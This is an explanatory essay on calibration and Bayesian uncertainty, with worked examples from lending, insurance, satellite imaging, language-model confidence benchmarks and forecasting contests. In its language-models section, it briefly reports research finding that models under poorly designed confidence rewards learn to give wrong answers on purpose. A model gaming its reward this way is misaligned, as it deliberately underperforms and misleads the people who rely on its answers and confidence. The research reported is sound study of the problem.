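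Minderer and colleagues found that the network families that were best calibrated on ordinary photographs were also the best calibrated on drawings and distorted pictures, so they hoped that good calibration on familiar images would generally carry over to unforeseen ones. Ovadia and colleagues had found that it carried over little, but they compared corrections to the same network rather than different architectures.

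### Temperature scaling in 2026

Temperature scaling is still the standard correction, but recent work has found that it can fall short even on familiar data. Most data sets record one correct label per case. If 60 out of 100 people choose one label and 40 choose another, the data set keeps only the majority's choice, and a network that gives it 95% looks well calibrated. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared the usual temperature with one fitted to the full range of human judgements. The second was higher in all nine tests, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. The difference changed the Brier score by only 0.003 on average for photographs, but by 0.079, a large amount, for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The language models tested were small, and in four of the six language tests they were right only about half the time, so the size of the effect in current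 models is uncertain. The same problem would arise wherever experts often disagree about the right label, such as in diagnosing from medical scans.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested networks that classify satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one was a random baseline. On clear images, the two trained groups performed almost equally, with an accuracy of about 84% and an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04.

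Adding artificial clouds to the images lowered accuracy much more than confidence. The clouds had five levels, covering from about a fifth of the image to all of it. Average accuracy fell to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth. Temperature scaling, with a temperature fitted on 400 clear images, did not reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) at the third level. The average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 in the satellite group, and from 0.241 to 0.251 in the group that had learned from everyday photographs.

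Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that gives a distribution over possible functions. This roughly halved the gap between average confidence and accuracy under heavy cloud, but tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Whether the Gaussian process is the better choice depends on how often the sky is cloudy and how harmful a confident mistake would be.

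Calibration on familiar images carried over poorly here. The encoders' ECE rankings on clear images barely predicted their rankings at the third cloud level, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The clouds were artificial, and Lehmann and colleagues did not adjust the encoders themselves to the task, whereas Minderer and colleagues did so for nearly all of theirs. Calibration might carry over better with full training, but that would need to be tested on cloudy images.

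### Language models

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is also a classifier. Its classes are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step a softmax gives the probability of every token coming next. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text with the cross-entropy loss and usually processes each passage about once. Błasiok and colleagues expect good calibration under these conditions.

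That calibration applies to the next token, though, not to whether an answer is true. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, a model might assign 60% to "Canberra" and 30% to "The", which could begin a sentence that also names Canberra. Neither figure is the probability that the answer will be right. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter. Many companies also don't let users see the token probabilities.

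The alternative is to ask the model to write down its confidence, for example "80%". This works with any model. The number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and how well it matches the facts depends on what training rewarded.

After the first stage, companies usually train the model on human feedback. People compare answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these are the true chances that each is right. If raters prefer right answers, the model gets more reward by always giving the first, so the training moves its probability from 60% towards 100%. Always giving the likelier answer is sensible for a chatbot, but the token probability no longer reflects the chance of being right. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence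 that human feedback distorts the probabilities inside a model, and give it as a reason to rely on stated confidence instead.

Many recent models also go through training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so there is no incentive for it to be accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyse rewards that would supply one. In a scheme from earlier work, a model that states confidence $c$ receives $1-(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $-c^2$ if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

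$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2]-(1-p)\,c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

This is highest at $c=p$, so it rewards stating confidence honestly. Its value there is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also rewards answering as well as possible.

It is easy to design a reward that lacks the second property. For example, if the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets an expected reward of at most −0.24. It can get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models do learn to give some wrong answers on purpose under badly designed rewards of this kind.

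ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues, July 2026) measures the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

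Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than calibrated guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. It was among the newest models tested, so newer models don't always score better. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

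A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, which matters when comparing the model with the human. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have been calibrated and scored 0.143. It scored 0.103, so its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The volunteer was right about 70% of the time, for which the same calculation gives roughly 0.21. The volunteer's actual score was 0.105, and this larger improvement means the volunteer was considerably better than the model at telling which answers were right. With one person and 200 questions, the difference between 0.103 and 0.105 is not meaningful.

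Later work suggests why some models use so few values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three smaller open models for their confidence on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values. The researchers then trained one of the models with the reward in the formula above. Its ECE fell, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a harder test, its accuracy fell by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

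This happens because such training has the model try out responses and strengthens those that earn more reward. If the model states "30%" only once in a thousand attempts, the training can hardly ever reward it for doing so. Wang and colleagues therefore first had the model practise the whole range of values, which improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers. The weakness seems to come from the training method rather than from a limit on what networks can express.

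### Forecasting contests

Questions about future events are a harder test because the answers cannot be in any model's training data. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which people and AI systems (bots) give probabilities for events such as a company filing for a stock-market listing before a certain date. The bots are usually language models that can search the news. Metaculus ranks the entrants with a proper scoring rule.

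*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. On a scale where zero means equally good, the bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer gap is small compared with the variation between questions and could easily be chance (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove the two teams are equal.

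*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the best human forecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed on the institute's own test. The superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, made their forecasts for this test in 2024, so the comparison relies on an adjustment for the difficulty of different questions. Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* in August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup. He works with a company that builds such systems.

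Some of the success on ForecastBench may come from the current prediction-market prices that part of the test shows to forecasters. These prices are already good probabilities. *The copier line* (2026) calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it, so a system could do well on those questions by copying the price.

The results also vary widely between systems. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, it scored −12.08 against the professionals, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. A buyer who picks a system without checking its record should expect much worse performance than the headline result.

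Even so, the contests are strong evidence that systems built on deep networks can give useful probabilities. They do so without a prior, a posterior or a theorem about error rates, so the only evidence of their reliability is their record on past questions, and it applies only to similar questions.

### Average calibration and the unfamiliar case

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing between cases, so good calibration doesn't show which cases were unfamiliar. Suppose a network gives each of 2,000 loan applicants a 2% risk of default. The 1,800 who resemble past borrowers default at a rate of 1.5%, while the other 200, whose trades rarely appear in the records, default at a rate of 6.5%. The overall rate is exactly 2%, as predicted, but the network's output doesn't distinguish the 200 from the rest.

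Such calibration can fail when the mix of applicants changes. If the lender advertises in the unusual trades and they grow to half of all applicants, the default rate at a stated 2% rises to 4%, above the break-even point, even though neither group has changed its behaviour.

Lehmann and colleagues draw the same distinction and suggest a test for it. If confidence is lower where the network is likely to be wrong, then setting aside the least confident 10% of cases should raise accuracy on the rest. It did on clear images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the clouds thickened, because the network was confident in many of its wrong answers. A hospital that sends only low-confidence scans to a doctor would have the same problem if its scanner developed a fault, and the doctor might never see the scans that most need a second look.

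Ovadia and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

Language models did better on the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench. The stronger models mostly stated 25%, the right figure for a blind guess, although they picked the correct option somewhat more often than that. But the wording of such a question shows that nobody could answer it from memory. By contrast, a loan application from someone in an unusual trade has the same fields as any other, so only a comparison with past records would show how few earlier borrowers were similar.

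## How does Bayesian modelling produce uncertainty?

A Bayesian model averages the predictions from all possible parameter values, weighting each value by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data, whereas ordinary training keeps only the values that fit best. The predictive distribution is wider when few earlier borrowers resemble an applicant, because many different parameter values fit the records about equally well but give different predictions for that applicant.

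### Bayes' rule and the posterior predictive

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $D$ for the data. Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ gives the probability of each parameter value before seeing the data, and $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the likelihood, which ordinary training maximises. Multiplying the two gives each value's relative probability given the data, and dividing by $p(D)$ makes these probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, $p(\theta\mid D)$.

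A prediction for a new case $y^*$ with inputs $x^*$ is then an average over the posterior, the *posterior predictive*:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

The integral adds up the predictions from all parameter values, each in proportion to that value's posterior probability. In the tiny network whose weight $w$ could not be determined from the data, the values 0, 1 and 2 gave default risks of 99.99%, 88% and 0.7% for an applicant with debts of ten times their income. These values fit the records equally well, so if the lender considers them equally likely before seeing the records, they remain equally likely afterwards. The posterior predictive risk is then the average of the three risks, 63%. This figure still rests on little information, but it avoids the near-certainty that two of the three weights would have produced alone.

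### A lender with no defaults

Suppose a lender has made 200 loans and every borrower has repaid. If the loans are independent and share the same default rate $\theta$, the likelihood is $(1-\theta)^{200}$. This is highest at $\theta=0$, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the default rate is zero. In *Credibility Procedures* (1950), the actuary Arthur Bailey called such estimates "suicidal" for an insurer, since the most likely outcome of many policies is no loss, and a premium based on that outcome would cover nothing. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) makes the same objection for banks with unusually reliable borrowers.

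A Bayesian lender starts with a prior. The usual choice for an unknown rate is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and whose mean is $a/(a+b)$. Suppose experience elsewhere suggests a rate of around 2%, and the lender chooses Beta(1,49). This prior has a mean of 2% and puts a 95% probability on rates below 5.9%. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives

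$$(1-\theta)^{48}\times(1-\theta)^{200}=(1-\theta)^{248},$$

which is the shape of a Beta(1,249) distribution. In general, $d$ defaults among $n$ loans turn Beta($a$,$b$) into Beta($a+d$, $b+n-d$). The posterior mean is 1/250, or 0.4%, and there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.2%. The clean record has lowered the estimate a lot without removing the uncertainty.

That uncertainty matters more for a batch of loans than for a single one. The chance that the next borrower defaults is the posterior mean. Suppose the lender makes 100 new loans of $10,000, each earning $400 if the borrower repays. Four defaults would make the batch lose money. If the default rate were known to be 0.4%, the chance of four or more defaults would be 0.07%. Under the posterior predictive distribution, the chance is 0.65%, about nine times as high, because it accounts for the possibility that the true rate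 is 1% or 2% and the lender has been lucky so far.

The answer also depends on the prior. A flat prior, Beta(1,1), treats all rates between 0% and 100% as equally likely. The table compares the two priors for lenders who have never had a default:

| Loans, all repaid | Beta(1,49): mean | Beta(1,49): 95% upper bound | Flat: mean | Flat: 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4% | 4.2% | 4.5% | 13.3% |
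| 200 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

The choice of prior hardly matters with 2,000 loans, but with 20, whether to lend at all depends on it. The next loan has an expected gain of about $250 under the first prior and an expected loss of about $73 under the flat one. The flat prior is also less neutral than it looks, because its mean is 50%, and a lender who believed that would not have started lending.

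Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, connects these figures to the frequentist approach. Banks often use an upper confidence bound as a cautious estimate of the default rate. Tasche proves that, for independent defaults, this bound equals the Bayesian upper bound under a prior that gives slightly more weight to high rates. For 200 loans without a default, the bound is 1.5%, the same after rounding as under a flat prior. So in this simple case the two meanings of "principled", coherence and a long-run guarantee, lead to nearly the same number.

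Both depend on the assumption that defaults are independent, and Tasche's calculations suggest that this can matter far more than the prior. With one default among 1,000 borrowers, the flat prior and the more cautious prior both give a mean of 0.20%. If the borrowers' fortunes also depend on a shared economy, the flat prior's estimate rises to 1.7% when that dependence is in the middle of the range that international banking rules assume for companies, and to 2.7% when it is at the top. A quiet year may mean that the borrowers are safe or that the economy was good, so 1,000 loans from one year contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. A posterior accounts for uncertainty within the assumed model, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

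### Straight lines and distance from the data

So far every borrower had the same default rate. In *Bayesian linear regression*, the prediction depends on inputs. The model is

$$y=\phi(x)^{\top}w+\varepsilon,$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the inputs (usually with a constant 1 for the intercept), $w$ lists the coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the prior on $w$ is normal and $\sigma^2$ is known, the posterior is normal too. With $S$ for the posterior's table of variances and covariances, the predictive variance is

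$$\sigma^2+\phi(x)^{\top}S\,\phi(x).$$

The first term is aleatoric and stays the same however many data arrive. The second is epistemic. With a single input and a very vague prior, it becomes

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\right),$$

so it grows with the squared distance from the average past case, $\bar x$.

Suppose the lender uses a borrower's debt-to-income ratio to predict how many days late they will pay their instalments. It has data on 100 past borrowers, with ratios spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 days. The epistemic standard deviation is 0.5 days in the middle of the data, 1 day at a ratio of 3, and 4.9 days at a ratio of 10. Including the noise, the total standard deviation at a ratio of 10 is 7 days.

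However, the second term, like the standard errors of logistic regression, is valid only if the straight line continues beyond the data. With 10,000 borrowers between 0 and 3, the epistemic standard deviation at 10 shrinks to about half a day, even though the lender still has no borrowers with debts that high.

### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a prior over whole curves. It gives the heights of the curve at any finite list of inputs a joint normal distribution. The modeller chooses a *kernel*, a function that sets how closely the heights at two inputs are related. A common one is

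$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the curve's height before any data, and $\ell$ is the distance over which the curve can change appreciably. Nearby inputs have similar heights, and distant ones are almost unrelated. The predictive variance again has an exact formula:

$$\sigma^2+s^2-\mathbf{k}_x^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x$$

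$K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of past borrowers, $\mathbf{k}_x$ contains those between the new applicant and each past borrower, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is the amount by which the data reduce the model's uncertainty about this applicant. If the applicant resembles none of the past borrowers, every entry of $\mathbf{k}_x$ is close to zero and the uncertainty stays near its prior level.

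Suppose $s$ is 10 days, $\ell$ is 1 and the noise is 5 days again, and there is only one past borrower, with a debt ratio of 3. The standard deviation of the curve is 4.5 days at a ratio of 3, 8.4 days at 4, and 9.9 days at 5. At a ratio of 10, it is back to 10 days. It would still be 10 days there if the lender had 10,000 past borrowers with ratios between 0 and 3, whereas the straight-line model would then leave almost no uncertainty about the line.

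However, the kernel is an assumption. With $\ell$ set to 10 instead of 1, that single borrower at 3 would lower the standard deviation at 10 to 7.1 days. Modellers can estimate $\ell$ from the data, but data between 0 and 3 only show how quickly the curve bends in that range.

### Borrowing from the group

A prior of 2% could be based on other lenders' records. A *hierarchical model* includes those records in the calculation. It gives each lender, or each client of an insurer, its own parameter, and treats these parameters as draws from a group distribution whose average and spread it also estimates. The less data a client has, the more its estimate is pulled away from its own record and towards the group's average. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

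Insurers had a formula for it long before the name. *Credibility theory* estimates a client's expected yearly claims as

$$Z\,\bar x+(1-Z)\,\mu,\qquad Z=\frac{n}{n+k},$$

where $\bar x$ is the client's own average over $n$ years and $\mu$ is the group's. The open textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* defines $k$ as the variance of a single client's claims from year to year, divided by the variance of the true averages between clients. If claims vary by $600 from year to year and the clients' true averages by $300 (both standard deviations), $k$ is 4. One year of data then has a weight of 1/5, or 0.2. A client with $1,000 of claims in a first year, in a group that averages $500, gets an estimate of $600. Only after 16 years does the client's own record have a weight of 0.8.

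The lender without defaults fits the same formula. For a Beta prior, $k$ is $a+b$, here 50, so 200 loans have a weight of 200/250, or 0.8. The estimate is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 2%, which is the posterior mean of 0.4%. The prior therefore counts for as much as 50 earlier loans with one default. Mayerson, in *A Bayesian View of Credibility* (1964), recommends this way of thinking to actuaries who are unsure how far to trust their current rates. If they believe the accident frequency is 10%, give or take half a percentage point, their belief counts for as much as about 3,600 observations, but only about 220 if the margin is two points.

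Either Whitney or Bailey could be credited with first linking the formula to Bayes, depending on what counts as a link. In *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), Whitney used "inverse probability", an old name for Bayesian reasoning, to derive $Z=Pn/(Pn+K)$ for American insurance for injured workers, where $P$ is the group's accident rate. He needed several approximations and left $K$ to judgment. Mayerson credits Bailey, who in 1950 derived the formula exactly from Bayes' rule in two cases: yes/no outcomes with a Beta prior, and counts of claims with a Gamma prior. Bailey was arguing against the textbooks of the time, which treated knowledge from outside the data as worthless. Bühlmann, in *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), then showed that the formula is the best straight-line approximation to the Bayesian posterior mean for any distributions with finite variances.

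The formula is still in use. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026) applies it to group life insurance and mentions its use in car insurers' bonus systems. *A Bayesian workflow for securitizing casualty insurance risk* (2024) notes that partial pooling in a hierarchical model has the same mathematical form as Whitney's weighting.

The credibility formula, however, gives an expected cost with no distribution around it. Bailey also derived the remaining average squared error, which is the variance between clients multiplied by $1-Z$ when the posterior mean is linear, but this doesn't give the chance of a ruinous year either. Arandjelović, Shevchenko and Tzougas (2026) point out in *On the Approximation of Posterior Laws in Compound Loss Models* that tail probabilities generally can't be recovered from a posterior's mean and variance. They require the full posterior predictive.

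A full hierarchical model provides uncertainty estimates but requires more assumptions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimates crash rates for Waymo's driverless taxis from 648 crashes over 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas. The model gives each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, and this partial pooling predicts much better than treating each city separately. For a city that Waymo has not entered, the model uses a Gaussian process whose kernel measures how similar the cities' streets and traffic are, so the estimate depends most on data from the cities it resembles.

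Data from four cities provide little information about how much cities differ in general, so the prior on that spread has a large effect. With a standard default prior, Jang's predictions for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude, which is useless for setting a premium, so Jang chose a tighter prior. That choice may well be sensible, but it makes the width of the final intervals partly the modeller's decision. Jang also estimates that it would take about twelve cities to detect any advantage from the similarity measure.

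### Computing the posterior

The examples with Beta and normal distributions have exact answers because their priors are *conjugate* to the likelihood, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior. Updating then takes a few additions or some matrix algebra. Arandjelović and colleagues regard conjugate models as benchmarks, since realistic features such as policy limits, late reports or very large claims usually break conjugacy. In the lender example, any correlation between defaults breaks it too.

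The integral in the denominator, $p(D)$, is hard to compute when a model has many parameters. With one parameter, a computer can approximate it by evaluating prior times likelihood at 100 values and adding up the results. At the same resolution, two parameters need 10,000 combinations, and ten need $10^{20}$.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* avoids the integral by drawing a sample of parameter values from the posterior. Its simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, works as follows:

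1. Start from any parameter value and propose a small random change to it.
2. Calculate prior times likelihood at the new value and divide it by the same product at the old one. The unknown $p(D)$ cancels.
3. Move to the new value if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
4. Repeat many thousands of times and discard the early values, which still depend on the starting point.

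For the lender with 200 repaid loans, a proposal to move from a default rate of 0.4% to 0.8% has a ratio of $(0.992/0.996)^{248}$, or 0.37, so the algorithm accepts it 37% of the time. It always accepts the reverse move. In the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so averaging the predictions from the visited values approximates the posterior predictive.

Sampling from the posterior takes more computation as the number of parameters grows. Each step normally evaluates the likelihood on the whole data set, which takes longer for a larger model. A proposal that changes many parameters at once is also more likely to land somewhere implausible, so the algorithm has to take smaller steps and needs more of them to cross the posterior. Under idealised conditions, the number of steps the Metropolis algorithm needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters,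 so the total work grows roughly with the square of that number. Strong correlations between parameters slow it down further. Newer methods use the slope of the posterior to make longer moves. Jang used one of these methods, and *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation using Stan* (2024) uses Stan, a popular program built around them, to estimate a default rate and the correlation between borrowers together. Such software routinely handles a few hundred parameters, but a large network has millions or billions of weights.

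Gaussian processes have a different bottleneck. Their exact formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every past case, and the work grows with the cube of the number of cases. The calculation for 10,000 loans therefore takes about 1,000 times as long as for 1,000 loans.

Faster approximations exist, but they can distort the uncertainty they are meant to estimate. *Variational inference* replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, and Arandjelović and colleagues warn that it may understate the spread and distort tail probabilities. They instead train a neural network once to produce approximate posterior samples for many different claims records and priors, so an insurer need not run a new Markov chain for each. Where they can, they check its output against exact answers and long Markov chains.

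### Bayesian does not mean interpretable

A logistic regression with ten inputs, fitted by maximum likelihood, is interpretable but not Bayesian, because it has no prior or posterior. Putting a prior on its coefficients and averaging over the posterior makes it Bayesian, and it remains interpretable. A Gaussian process with fifty inputs is Bayesian, but its prediction is a weighted combination of all past cases, and few people could use it to explain why an applicant was refused.

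A simple scorecard (a table of points for each answer on the application form) therefore does not necessarily give a bank principled uncertainty. Most scorecards come from ordinary logistic regression and output a single probability, as a network does, although the bank can at least calculate a standard error for that probability.

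## When is Bayesian uncertainty itself wrong?

A model is *misspecified* when none of its parameter values matches the process that produced the data. Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among those values. As data accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on the one that fits best, and its intervals shrink around a wrong answer.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relationship is $y=x^2$, the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A modeller who doesn't know this fits a straight line by Bayesian linear regression, with a vague prior and a noise level estimated from the data. The best slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the average of $x$, 1/2, and the average of $y$, 1/3, so its equation is $y=x-1/6$. At $x=0$ it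 predicts −0.167, but the true mean is 0.

| Cases | Typical estimate of the mean at $x=0$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.167 | ±0.05 |
| 10,000 | −0.167 | ±0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.167 | ±0.0005 |

With 10,000 cases, the true value is more than 60 posterior standard deviations from the estimate. More data make this worse because each case adds evidence for the least bad line over the others. For example, after 100 cases, the likelihood typically favours $x-1/6$ by more than a billion to one over $0.75x$, which is exactly right at $x=0$ but fits worse elsewhere.

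The regression treats the curvature as extra noise, so its estimate of the noise rises from 0.1 to about 0.125, and its 95% interval for a new outcome is about ±0.24. That interval contains about 95% of new cases over all inputs, but only 78% at $x=0$, where the other 22% all lie above its upper limit. If $y$ were a loss, every miss there would be an underestimate of the loss. Beyond the data, at $x=2$, the estimated mean is 1.83 ± 0.01 and the true mean is 4.

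This is about as simple and interpretable as a model can be. Its simplicity does help in one way, since a plot of the data would show the curve immediately, whereas no single plot would show it with thirty inputs.

The general result has the same form. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that under standard conditions the posterior concentrates on the parameter value with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the true process $g$:

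$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim g}\!\left[\ln\frac{g(y)}{p(y\mid\theta)}\right]$$

This is the value with the highest expected log-likelihood, so maximum likelihood also converges to it. More data weakens the influence of the prior, but generally not the effect of a wrong model.

By uncertainty, scientists often mean something other than the width of a posterior. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the muon, a particle whose measured magnetism disagrees with the standard theory of particle physics. More measurements of the same kind would narrow a posterior over the theory's parameters, but they would not make physicists more confident in the theory's best-fitting version.

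### When the error rates are right

A 95% posterior interval, usually called a *credible interval*, has the correct long-run error rate with enough data if the model is regular and correctly specified, has a fixed number of parameters, and uses a prior that doesn't rule out the truth. Under these conditions, by the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem*, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate as the data grow, with the inverse of the information matrix as its covariance. The credible interval therefore comes to match an ordinary confidence interval.

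How much data this takes depends on the number of parameters, $d$. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2023) proves that for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, having many more than $d^2$ cases is enough, up to a factor that depends on the model. The best earlier result required $d^3$. For a scorecard with 10 coefficients, $d^2$ is 100, and many lenders have far more loans than that. For a million parameters, $d^2$ is a trillion, though the theorem doesn't cover large networks anyway because they are singular.

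Under misspecification, even in small models, the posterior's width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one data set to another. It can be too narrow or too wide (*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, 2023). For the straight line with 10,000 cases, the correct width would be ±0.0053 instead of ±0.0049. That difference is trivial next to the error of 0.167, which no adjustment for sampling variation would remove.

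### The posterior as a weighted ensemble

Melev and Kauermann build their case against Bayesian uncertainty in machine learning on the limits of this theorem. Modern networks have too many parameters for the data to outweigh the prior, and nobody has clear guidance on which prior to choose. They add that Bayes' rule is also the solution of an optimisation problem. Among all distributions $q$ over the parameters, the posterior minimises

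$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[-\ln p(D\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The first term is small if $q$ favours parameter values that fit the data, and the second is small if $q$ stays close to the prior. The formula does not measure error rates. Melev and Kauermann conclude that a posterior is best read as a weighted ensemble, a collection of models with a weight for each. A 90% interval is then a range that contains 90% of the ensemble's weight, given this prior. Checking whether such intervals contain the truth 90% of the time requires a separate test.

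One test on simulated data used a linear regression with 20 coefficients and only 30 cases. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 21 priors tested had centres from −10 to 10 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. Coverage of the 90% prediction intervals was always below 90%, and it fell to about 50% for the priors centred furthest from zero.

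This simulation is weaker evidence than it looks. With the prior centred on 10, a typical true coefficient is seven standard deviations from the prior mean, so the simulation mainly shows that a confident and badly wrong prior does harm when data are scarce. If the true coefficients came from the prior, 90% intervals would contain 90% of outcomes on average, by the rules of probability. The prior centred on zero is slightly wider than the true distribution, so coverage there should be at least 90%. A shortfall there suggests a numerical problem or chance, since the results average only ten runs.

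The posterior can solve an optimisation problem and still be a conditional probability, just as the average of a list of numbers is also the value that minimises the sum of squared distances to them. The argument from optimisation is therefore inconclusive too.

A Bayesian can also reply that belief and long-run frequency are answers to different questions. The lender with 200 repaid loans wants to know how likely the next borrower is to default, not how often a procedure would succeed over many imaginary sets of 200 loans. Melev and Kauermann accept that frequentist methods have similar trouble with large models, because their guarantees often assume the right class of models too, and retraining a network many times to see how its estimates vary takes a lot of computation and gives inaccurate results.

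The reply works only if the prior expresses somebody's belief. A lender can defend a prior with a mean default rate of 2% by pointing to experience elsewhere. Nobody has beliefs about the millionth weight of a network, and the usual prior for it is a convenient default. Jewson makes the milder point that in ordinary models, priors and likelihoods are nearly always approximations of what the user believes. Melev and Kauermann's reading seems right for large networks, though mainly because the priors don't express anyone's beliefs and the theorem is missing. Their argument is much weaker for a small model with plenty of data or a prior that someone can defend.

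### Mortgage models before 2008

Simple models have failed badly in practice. From 2002, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee a large share of American mortgages, used a stress test to set part of their capital requirement. The test predicted mortgage defaults with a form of logistic regression that had a handful of inputs, including the loan's age and its size relative to the value of the home. The regulator fitted the model to mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and published every coefficient. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, which eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

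Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the stress-test model's default forecasts for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They gave the model the house prices and interest rates that later occurred, so bad economic forecasts can't explain its errors. For 2007 and 2008, it predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual figures were about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

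The relationship between the inputs and default had changed. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, recent data gave an estimate of sixteen times as likely. The regulator never re-estimated the model. Frame and colleagues found that doing so every quarter would have cut the forecast errors during the housing bust by about half, and that adding credit scores and other missing variables would have reduced them further. They suggest that the legal duty to publish the whole model may have discouraged changes.

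Measuring uncertainty about the coefficients would have given little warning. With 100,000 independent loans and a default rate of 0.5%, the standard error of that rate is only 0.02 percentage points. A Bayesian version of the same model would have had a narrow posterior around nearly the same forecast.

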